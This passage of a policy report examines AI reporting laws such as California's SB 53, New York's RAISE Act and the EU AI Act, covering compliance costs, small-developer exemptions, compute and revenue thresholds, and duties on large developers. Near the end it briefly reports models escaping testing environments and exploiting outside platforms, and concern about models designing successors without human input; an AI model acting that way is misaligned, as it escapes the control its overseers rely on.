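The other two figures concern different rules. Richardson and Tanenblatt cite "industry estimates" that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. A 2021 study for the European Commission on the draft AI Act gives 17% as an upper estimate for high-risk systems at companies with none of the required controls in place. Richardson and Tanenblatt's other figure, nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses, is for California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements. Appenzeller and Perault also warn of "steep compliance costs" but give no amount.

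Duties that consist almost entirely of reporting make better comparisons. Furchtgott-Roth divides the greenhouse programme's $303 million cost among 8,200 reporters, which gives just under $37,000 each, though she suspects the official total is too low. The hours come to about 320 per reporter, close to the 330 that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal implied for each AI company. If an hour costs the same for AI companies (about $95, excluding equipment), reporting would cost each of them about $32,000.

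That estimate covers paperwork by companies that already know what their models can do. A developer that had to start testing for dangerous abilities would pay much more, so $344,000 is a poor guide to what a report costs. But even $32,000 is nearly twenty times what a standing report from a small developer was worth in the invented example.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

Much of the cost of a report is fixed. A company has to learn the rules and have a lawyer check the result whether it has one model or twenty. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* examines the economic case for exempting small businesses, which is that fixed costs are a greater burden on a small firm, while the benefit of regulating a firm usually grows with its size.

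The case is easy to write down. Suppose a rule costs a firm K plus k for each unit it produces, and lowers the harm from each unit from h_N to h_R. If the firm produces q units with or without the rule, the rule is worth applying only when (h_N − h_R) × q is greater than K + k × q, which means

q > K / (h_N − h_R − k)

If complying with a rule costs a firm $1 million plus $1 per unit, and the rule prevents $5 of harm per unit, the government should exempt firms that produce fewer than 250,000 units.

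Kaplow shows this reasoning is incomplete, because firms change how much they produce in response to the exemption. In his model, firms differ in efficiency, which the government cannot see, and a firm is exempt if it produces no more than a set quantity. The most efficient firms produce more than that and comply. The least efficient produce less than that, as they would without the rule. The firms in between produce exactly the exempt quantity, and some cut their output a good deal to do so.

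When a firm shrinks enough to become exempt, everyone else can end up better or worse off, because the firm does more harm per unit but produces fewer units. Suppose a regulated firm makes 1,000 units that each do $1 of harm, then becomes exempt by shrinking to 400 units. Total harm falls from $1,000 to $800 if each unit now does $2 of harm, but rises to $1,600 if each does $4.

His most surprising result is that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a larger exemption. A firm that is indifferent between staying large and shrinking to qualify for the exemption would save as much in compliance costs by shrinking as it would lose in profit. These amounts cancel out, leaving only the change in harm. If unregulated production is harmful enough, it is best to have no exemption, however expensive compliance is.

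The model fits AI reporting only loosely. It assumes that harm grows with output and that compliance itself reduces harm. But a small laboratory could do great harm with one AI model, and a report reduces harm only if it leads someone to act. Still, the model undermines the common argument that small developers should be exempt simply because compliance is expensive. It also draws attention to activity that moves to exempt firms. Kaplow cites evidence that American air quality suffered partly because production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited.

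France provides the best-known evidence that firms adjust their size. At 50 employees, a French firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, counted 416 manufacturing firms with exactly 49 employees and 160 with exactly 50. They calculated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 1.3 percentage point increase in labour costs. The loss to the economy was less than 1% of GDP if wages could fall to absorb the cost, but 4% to 5%, mainly through unemployment, if they could not.

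*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) explains the same cluster with a much lighter burden. It estimates a one-off cost of about one employee's yearly salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%, and finds that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. So a cluster below a threshold shows that firms are avoiding the threshold, but is little evidence of how heavy the duty is.

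Kaplow cites studies of American securities law in which firms also stayed small to avoid stricter reporting, and in which exempt firms' reports were worse than those of firms slightly above the threshold. These effects make the costs of disclosure rules hard to measure. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes the same difficulty.

A company near California's $500 million revenue threshold would be foolish to turn away customers to avoid a report that costs $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue. Stopping a training run just short of a compute threshold might be more tempting, especially if the last few percent of training adds little to the model. Under either kind of threshold, widening the gap between the duties of large and small developers makes evasion more likely.

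### More reports than anyone can read

Reading reports costs much less than writing them, but an agency can hire only so many people. Suppose, in the invented example, that an analyst who costs $200,000 a year needs two weeks for each report. One analyst could read the six large developers' reports in about 12 weeks. Reading the 2,000 small developers' reports would take 80 analysts a full year and cost $16 million, on top of the $2 billion the companies had already spent.

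Agencies struggle even with familiar reports. When the EPA postponed its greenhouse gas reporting deadline in October 2026, it said that its reporting software would not be ready in time and that it needed longer to consider more than 50,000 comments on its plan to abolish most of the programme, according to The National Law Review. An agency that wants to end a programme has little reason to hurry, so the delay may not be entirely due to limited capacity.

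Too many reports can also make the good ones less useful. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, who use the reports to decide whom to investigate. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how banks respond to fines for failing to report money launderers. Because banks pay no fine for reporting an innocent customer, higher fines lead them to report people they hardly suspect. If they report nearly everyone, the reports no longer help the authorities choose. Takáts found the American evidence consistent with his model, and suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

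If the law punished missing reports heavily and unnecessary ones not at all, AI developers would have an incentive to report too much. A cautious company would report every strange output, and a small company without a safety team would have the most trouble telling which ones mattered. Charging a fee for each report would discourage this, but it would also discourage small developers from reporting something important. A precise definition of a reportable incident would reduce unnecessary reports and deter fewer important ones.

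AI regulators have an advantage over the authorities in Takáts's model because they can usually tell from the sender's name which reports to read first. Suppose the agency in the example can read 100 of the 2,006 reports it receives. If it chose at random, it would expect to read 0.14 of the 2.8 decisive reports a year. If it read the large developers' reports first, it would read all 1.8 of their decisive ones and have time for 94 reports from small developers. It would then find a decisive report from a small developer about once every 21 years, while the small developers still spent $2 billion a year.

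## The criteria that sort developers into tiers

Before an agency can pick out large developers' reports to read, it needs a rule for deciding which developers are large. Laws use triggers, which are measurable facts that bring a developer under a duty. Developers that meet the same triggers form a tier. California's SB 53 uses two triggers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. A frontier developer has many more duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. In September 2025, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents.

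Legislators could have chosen other triggers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Others prefer a trigger based on what a model can do or how many people use it, or prefer to let an agency decide.

| Trigger | Example | Who measures it | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
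| Training compute | 10^26 operations (US states), 10^25 (EU) | The developer; compute providers can partly check | Before training, as an estimate |
| Training cost | $100 million (SB 1047) | The developer's accountants | Before training, as a budget |
| Revenue | $500 million a year (California) | The developer's accountants | After the year ends |
| Research spending | $1 billion a year (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | The developer's accountants | At the start of the year, as a plan |
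| Tested capability | No agreed line | The developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator | After training, sometimes long after |
| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users (EU) | The developer or the platform | After release |
| Designation | The agency's judgement | The agency | Once the agency knows enough |

Bommasani and colleagues judge a trigger by when it becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, commented on the group's draft in their own names. Their comment, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, adds four tests: how closely the trigger follows the risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily a company can tell whether it meets the trigger, and how well the trigger keeps up with the technology. None of the seven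 triggers passes every test.

### Training compute

Compute is the usual criterion because developers have to estimate it to plan a training run, so they know early that a duty is coming, and an agency can ask about a model before it exists. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, add that compute is quantifiable and verifiable afterwards. They also argue that a high threshold spares small companies and universities, which can't afford such runs. They treat the threshold as a first filter that should lead to closer scrutiny, and want a way to update it.

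Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nothing in the research literature links 10^26 operations to danger. Supporters of SB 1047 picked the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. But OpenAI's next important model, o1, released in September 2024, improved mainly by using more computation on each answer. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to systems of hundreds of small models working together, which could be as dangerous as one large model even if none of the small models reaches the threshold.

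Arnold and Bernardo accept that compute at the time of use matters, but point out that when two models use the same amount, the one with more training tends to do better. These claims are compatible. Training compute ranks models fairly well if they were made at about the same time with similar methods, and badly if they were made years apart. A fixed threshold applies to models from different years, so it works less well as it ages.

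Thresholds based on other measures of a model's size also become outdated. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than one billion parameters. Two years later, according to Appenzeller and Perault, most commercial models exceeded that threshold, and open-weight models had as many as 670 billion parameters.

A compute threshold also needs a rule for developers that start from someone else's model. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That is nearly as much compute as Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B from scratch, so hardly any fine-tuning would have qualified. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a company that downloads a model does not have to count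 the compute the original developer used to train it.

### Counting the operations

A developer's compute total depends on which stages of training the law counts. When governments first wrote these thresholds, experts assumed that about 99% of the compute went into pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the later stages took 10% to 20%. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining. The total is about 1.06 × 10^26 if later stages make up 10% of it, and 1.19 × 10^26 if they make up 20%. California's act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this developer would exceed its threshold of 10^26, but would fall below it if the act counted only pretraining.

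Other questions about counting compute are harder. If one model writes the text that another learns from, it is unclear whether the first model's compute counts toward the second's total. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, which raises the question of whether the repeated work counts. If models one day keep learning while people use them, training would never end. An AI system might also discover a better design for its successor, which would then need far less compute. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

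*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a project used, including discarded versions, repeated work and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from. The paper contrasts this with guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would count only the end-to-end training run and leave out repeated work and discarded branches. The difference can decide whether a developer has any duties. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer uses 7 × 10^25 on the final run, 2 × 10^25 on discarded versions and 3 × 10^25 on a teacher model. The final run alone is below the threshold, but the whole project is above it, at 1.2 × 10^26.

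DeepSeek's $6 million figure came from a narrow count of this kind. It covered V3 but left out the cost of an R1 model that V3 had partly learned from. Each model contributed to the other, so it is unclear where one's training ends and the other's begins.

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave two things out of the count. The first is work done only to reduce risks, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, because counting it would discourage developers from doing it. Developers would have to justify each of these exclusions in an itemised, auditable report. The second is models and data that others have released freely, partly because nobody can reliably find out what it took to make them. This exception needs a limit, or a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. They suggest that regulators count anything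 the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

For models trained from scratch, these disputes matter only near a threshold. As Arnold and Bernardo note, companies can usually tell which side of a threshold they are on when the differences are tenfold. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations is above the American threshold by any sensible method of counting.

No way of counting development costs is satisfactory for models derived from other models. Appenzeller and Perault cite a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own reasoning model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, the research that went into those outputs cost millions, and all the research behind the models involved cost close to $1 billion.

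### Training cost

A cost threshold adjusts to cheaper hardware without a change in the law. Legislators added the $100 million condition to SB 1047, which at first used only a compute threshold, for this reason.

Estimates from 2024 put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. At that price, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition was already stricter than the compute condition. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, $100 million would buy 3.5 × 10^26 operations by 2027. A cost threshold therefore covers only developers with large budgets, but it also exempts increasingly large models as computing gets cheaper.

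Cost is at least as hard to assign as compute. If one company spends $40 million on a base model and another spends $10 million fine-tuning it, the second company's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the base model is counted. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments and failed attempts. If a law counted all of that, a model whose final run cost $10 million could reach a $100 million threshold.

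Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with a developer covered if it crosses either one. A developer can keep its compute down by paying people to write training data, or keep its costs down by having a model generate the data, but it is harder to keep both low. SB 1047 would have covered only developers that exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could have escaped by staying below either one. New York's bill also had a $100 million floor for compute cost, but according to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's wording.

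### The size of the company

Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. Appenzeller and Perault favour it partly because a start-up may need to spend heavily on training long before it sells anything. They are vague about where to set the threshold. They mention a $550 billion cutoff from a congressional bill on market power, a Texas proposal for $100 billion, and a Colorado proposal for $5 million, which they consider too low. A $100 billion threshold would probably exempt OpenAI and Anthropic, and so leave out most of the developers that reporting laws are meant to cover.

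A revenue test also takes effect late. California's uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not enter the upper tier until 2028, however capable its models were before then.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can make an influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by number of employees. A size threshold can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying AI out. A law can exclude such companies by also requiring that the company has trained a frontier model, as California's does, but it can still miss small companies with influential models.

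Ball and Ramakrishnan propose sorting developers by research spending, which is more specific to AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous year, or plans to in the current one, on developing models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. This would include a start-up that spends that much but has no sales, and exclude a bank that only buys AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier, and expect that list to change more slowly than the list of leading models.

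They also think many of the risks come from the company as a whole. A developer may guard a valuable training method badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine two models that are harmless separately. A duty that applies only to particular models could miss all of these.

Research spending is harder to verify than revenue. Published accounts rarely separate AI research from other research, and a private company may publish no accounts. The agency would need the power to ask for the figures, and it would need a definition of research spending precise enough to stop a company from labelling researchers' salaries as something else.

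### Capability, users and designation

Testing a model for dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring what the public cares about, but there is no agreed way to do it. Bommasani and colleagues mention the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, as a comparable threshold. Laboratories can measure lead precisely and will get much the same answer, but nobody has an equally settled test for how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

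Test results also come late, because a developer can test a model properly only after training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a bad result brings new duties, developers have a reason not to test. This would be especially harmful while governments rely on developers for most of what they know about the risks. Arnold and Bernardo would reduce the problem by using compute to decide who must test, and the results to decide what happens next. Developers above the compute threshold would then have to test, but a small laboratory below it could still avoid the new duties by not testing.

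The number of users shows how many people would suffer if a model failed. One of the EU's criteria is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. But popularity doesn't make a model dangerous, and a developer may use a dangerous model only internally. Nobody has a complete count of an open-weight model's users, because people can copy the weights and run them privately.

Designation lets an agency respond to facts that a formula does not cover. The EU's AI Office can weigh a model's parameters, data, energy use, test results and market reach, and a panel of scientists can alert it to a model below the compute threshold. But companies cannot easily predict the decision, and the agency can designate only the models it has noticed.

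### Five developers

The next table applies the triggers to five invented developers. The rich laboratory sells a frontier model. The start-up has investors but no product yet. The foreign laboratory publishes its model's weights and trained the model with about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The biology firm has ten employees and has fine-tuned an open-weight model, which turns out to be good at designing toxins. The university has trained a modest language model for research.

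| Trigger | Rich laboratory | Start-up | Foreign laboratory | Biology firm | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Yes (5 × 10^26) | Yes (3 × 10^26) | No (6 × 10^24) | No (10^22) | No (10^23) |
| Training cost above $100 million | Yes ($200 million) | Yes ($120 million) | No ($10 million) | No ($30,000) | No ($300,000) |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes ($10 billion) | No (none) | No ($200 million) | No ($2 million) | Yes ($3 billion) |
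| AI research above $1 billion | Yes ($8 billion) | Yes ($1.2 billion) | No ($300 million) | No ($1 million) | No ($40 million) |
| Dangerous ability in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if anyone tests | No |
| 10,000 business users | Yes | No | Unknown | No | No |
| Designation | Likely | Likely, if the agency knows of the model | Likely | Only if someone tells the agency | No |

Every criterion covers the rich laboratory, so the choice hardly matters for the developers that have the most to report. Revenue is the worst criterion for the others, because it misses the start-up, which could easily pay for a report, and includes the university, which has nothing to report. California also requires frontier compute, which excludes the university, but it puts the start-up in the lower tier.

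Only capability tests and designation can cover the biology firm, and both depend on someone finding out what its model can do. Lowering the compute threshold would not help much, because a threshold of 10^22 operations would cover the firm but also every developer above the EU's 10^23 threshold for basic documentation, and many more.

The foreign laboratory falls below even the EU's threshold for the heaviest duties. Even if a state changed its triggers to include the laboratory, the state might struggle to enforce the duties against a company with no staff or property there.

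### Who is right about company size

Companies lobbying on this question mostly want criteria that suit them. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, wants exemptions based on revenue, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, objects to exempting small companies. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that both states focus on large developers and ignore the risks from smaller ones, including those that modify other people's models.

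CCIA made the same point in a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade group, which the Assembly committee quotes. The letter uses DeepSeek as its example of a small but risky developer. California's law doesn't cover DeepSeek because its models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The letter is right that the law misses some risky developers, but the remedy it implies, removing the revenue test, would not bring developers like DeepSeek under the law. It would only move small frontier developers like the start-up into the upper tier.

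Ball and Ramakrishnan admit the same weakness in their own proposal. They write that rules for large companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no "very good answer" for the rest. A second set of company rules could work if only a few more firms were involved. If there were thousands, strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead invest heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack.

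They treat this as a future problem, but open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only a few months in cyberattack tests.

The best available trigger for standing duties is probably frontier compute combined with research spending. Compute identifies developers near the frontier before training ends, and research spending shows which developers can afford to report, including start-ups without sales. Revenue is a reasonable substitute where an agency cannot check research budgets. The duty to report a dangerous ability should apply to any developer that finds one, because low compute or low research spending is not a good reason for an exemption.

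### Affiliates and avoidance

A developer's size depends on which other companies are counted with it. California adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a corporation cannot avoid the upper tier by putting its AI team in a subsidiary with no sales. The usual legal test for an affiliate is control, so a minority investor without control generally does not count, even if it pays for the training.

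The Assembly committee describes the affiliate rule as part of the revenue test only. If one company did the first half of a training run and a sister company finished it, each could claim to have used less than 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues would prevent this by defining a developer to include separate legal entities that formally work together on a model.

Any threshold gives companies near it some reason to stay below it, as French firms do at 50 employees. A company might split its spending between subsidiaries, stop training slightly early or label a cost favourably. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and agencies have long dealt with such behaviour. Courts can "pierce the veil" and treat a company and its owner as one, and in bankruptcy they can merge the assets of related companies. Labour law treats businesses that operate as a single enterprise as one employer,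 and bank regulators look at who controls whom.

These remedies should work better for AI than in most industries, because so few companies are near the threshold that an odd restructuring would be easy to notice. They work less well when a developer stops training early to stay below the threshold, since developers may also have honest reasons to stop. Smaller steps between tiers would do more to prevent this.

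### Who is on the list

Published accounts disagree about which companies California's SB 53 covers. CSIS, using public estimates of compute, lists only OpenAI and xAI as subject to the heavier duties. But Anthropic wrote, in a letter of support that the Assembly committee reprints, that the law would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

Anthropic's account of itself is more likely to be right than CSIS's, because Anthropic knows its own compute. But a company that wanted to stay off the list could keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues cite as a warning an earlier AI rule in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied. Researchers found widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders see no report and cannot tell whether the company broke the rule or was never subject to it.

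A public register would remove much of this uncertainty with little burden on developers. Each developer above the threshold would notify the agency once, and the agency would publish the developer's name and tier. The entry would reveal only that the developer had passed a threshold, which would be of little use to competitors. The register would also help employees, because SB 53 protects certain staff of frontier developers who report dangers, and they need to know whether their employer is a frontier developer before they risk reporting.

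Under a register, a developer that wanted to hide its compute would have to make a specific false claim rather than stay silent. The register would not expose the lie by itself, but an agency could check the claim against a compute provider's records.

### How the lines move

Arnold and Bernardo think that updating thresholds is perhaps the most important part of an AI law, because any fixed threshold will stop covering the right models. They list three obstacles: companies want to know their duties in advance, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own powers, and state agencies may lack the expertise. They propose reviews on fixed dates, proper notice, outside experts, and a clause in the law that limits updates. For example, the clause could restrict updates to models that are among the most advanced in at least one field or that materially increase a named risk.

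The EU has the most flexible system. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Maldonado explains that a developer whose model is wrongly included can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can designate models that the threshold wrongly omits. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

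California has given officials less power to change what the law covers with each attempt. SB 1047 would have created a board that could update which models were covered. Arnold and Bernardo remember the final text allowing only an adjustment for inflation, but the committee plainly describes the board's power. An earlier analysis from the California Legislature shows that a draft of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The final law only requires the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

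This process is slow. If legislators acted on the department's first recommendations during 2027 and the new law took effect the following January, as SB 53 did, the change would come a year after the recommendations. If algorithms improved threefold that year, which is the middle estimate, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start of the year would take 3.3 × 10^25 by the end. Casper and colleagues suggest updates every three or six months.

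The department may recommend criteria based on capability, which could reach small developers. But the aims of the review, as quoted in the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), favor a focus on large ones. The definitions must continue to cover models and developers at the frontier, and "well-resourced" frontier developers. Legislators dropped a draft clause that would have had the attorney general watch for dangerous small developers. They kept a finding, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law does not specifically assign any official to identify when those risks arise.

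Maldonado proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capability and revise it regularly. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states. If Congress copies that number into federal law without a way to change it, any mistake will be harder to correct than one in state law.

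### Two precedents

American banking law shows what can happen when legislators raise a size threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks with at least $50 billion in assets came under stricter federal supervision. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to supervise banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve chose lighter rules for most of them.

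Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. In March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and it failed. The government feared that the panic would spread to other banks, so it guaranteed all of the bank's deposits. It had to treat the bank as a threat to the whole system even though its assets were below the $250 billion line.

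The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first, but also the lighter rules and the Fed's own supervisors. The bank would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion. The lighter rules were only part of the problem, because supervisors had already found many weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them.

AI companies can grow even faster than that, so a tier based on last year's revenue can be out of date, like a stress test that comes three years late. The Federal Reserve also had the power to be stricter with banks of this size but did not use it. The EU's power to designate small models will be just as ineffective if the AI Office never uses it.

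The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made a different mistake with states that have hardly any nuclear material. From the 1970s, such a state could sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most of the agency's usual checks. The state did not have to send an initial inventory of its material, and the agency could not carry out routine inspections. This saved effort on both sides but left the agency little way to confirm that a state still qualified.

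In 2005 the IAEA's board tightened the terms of the exemption. A state that had a nuclear facility, or had decided to build one, no longer qualified. States that did qualify were still excused from most of the routine work, but they had to report the facts that justified their exemption. They now had to submit the inventory, give early notice of any plan to build a facility and accept inspections. States with old protocols had to agree to the change one by one, and some took many years, so it is better to write such terms into an exemption at the start.

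Much like a state under the old protocols, a developer slightly below California's compute threshold decides for itself that it is below and does not have to tell anyone. California could ask every developer above 10^25 operations to declare its largest training run once a year. By Epoch AI's count of publicly disclosed models, that would have meant about a dozen short statements in mid-2025.

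## Duties that fall on the largest developers

Declaring the size of a training run once a year takes little work, so a state could require a dozen companies to do it without much complaint. Other duties require a permanent safety team, outside experts or a lot of legal advice. The state laws impose most of these other duties only on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

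California's act (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) shares most of its wording with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In Europe the duties come from the AI Act and from a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models than any of the three states and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

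| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly | Sent to the AI Office; summary published where needed |
| Risk results at release | Summary published | Summary published | Summary published in machine-readable form | Report to the AI Office |
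| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | No separate periodic report |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | Code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Registration | None | Owners and contacts, every two years | Disclosure statement | Notice to the Commission on passing 10^25 operations |
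| Whistleblowers | Protection, plus an anonymous internal channel | No provision | Protection, with stronger internal duties | General EU whistleblower directive |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

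Summaries of the Illinois law differ on dates. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives 2027 for most of the act and 2028 only for the audits, but the text the legislature passed also delays the framework until 1 January 2028. The penalties and the disclosure statement in the table are based on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

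The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of a year's sales, while the European maximum would be $300 million. In California and New York, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never posts its release report breaks the law, but the attorney general can't seek a civil penalty under that law.

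### The safety framework

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. California's law lists ten topics for the framework, including which test results would count as dangerous, what safeguards follow, how the developer protects unreleased weights, and how these findings affect a decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. New York copied the list but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

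The states let each company decide how much danger is too much, then require it to keep to the limits it sets. The document is therefore mainly useful to the attorney general, who can sue a developer that breaks its own promises. It may also help a large customer choose between developers, or help legislators notice that a company has quietly relaxed its rules.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair point, since a legislature that had written test procedures into law in 2023 would probably have had to rewrite them several times by now. But a company that is penalized only for breaking its promises has a good reason to promise little. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the frameworks side by side, which would at least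 make the vague ones easy to spot.

Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

The duty to publish a safety framework adds little work for the largest developers. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing these frameworks voluntarily. A ten-person company would have to start from nothing and would most likely copy another company's framework nearly unchanged, so there is little reason to collect frameworks from companies that small.

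### Test results at release

Every frontier developer in the three states must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, including details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card, a document many companies already publish with a new model.

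Anyone can read these reports, which makes them useful to people an agency would never think to contact. A software company can prepare for a model that is good at finding security flaws. A university can check whether an outside group reproduced the developer's results. A smaller company building a product on the model can see which dangers the developer tested for.

The law allows developers to publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release. A report published at release gives defenders no head start on the model's first users, but it can still give them several months' warning of similar open-weight models.

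The reports also cover only catastrophic risk. In all three states that means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escape control. The definition excludes a model that helps thousands of people commit small frauds, however much money they steal, and a model that gives out dangerous information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

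It makes less sense to confine this duty to companies with high revenue. The start-up in the earlier example, which has a frontier model but no sales, would then have to publish a list of supported languages but no test results. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on one training run can afford to summarise its safety tests, and a lack of sales does not make its model safer.

### What happens inside the company

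Large frontier developers in the three states must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months unless they follow another reasonable schedule. The public never sees this summary, but it is probably the most valuable report in the upper tier. In California it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency. In New York it goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules, as the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

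The largest developers use models, sometimes for months, before any outsider has tested them. A small developer working with a downloaded model can tell an agency little that the agency could not learn by downloading the same model. When a leading developer finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, its own staff may be the only people who know. Reporting the finding then, rather than at release, gives a government more time to prepare.

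Some of the danger also arises before release. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It also describes concern about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A company attempting this would do it in-house and might have no release to report for a long time.

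The case of Anthropic's Mythos shows how late a government can learn what it needs to know about a model. According to CSIS, the White House became much more concerned about the safety of frontier AI after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, though it continued to oppose state regulation. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. The administration briefly considered requiring government review before such models were released, then settled on a voluntary scheme in June. Federal officials were working out what to do when some customers already had the model. An earlier confidential report might have given them more time, provided it reached someone who could use it.

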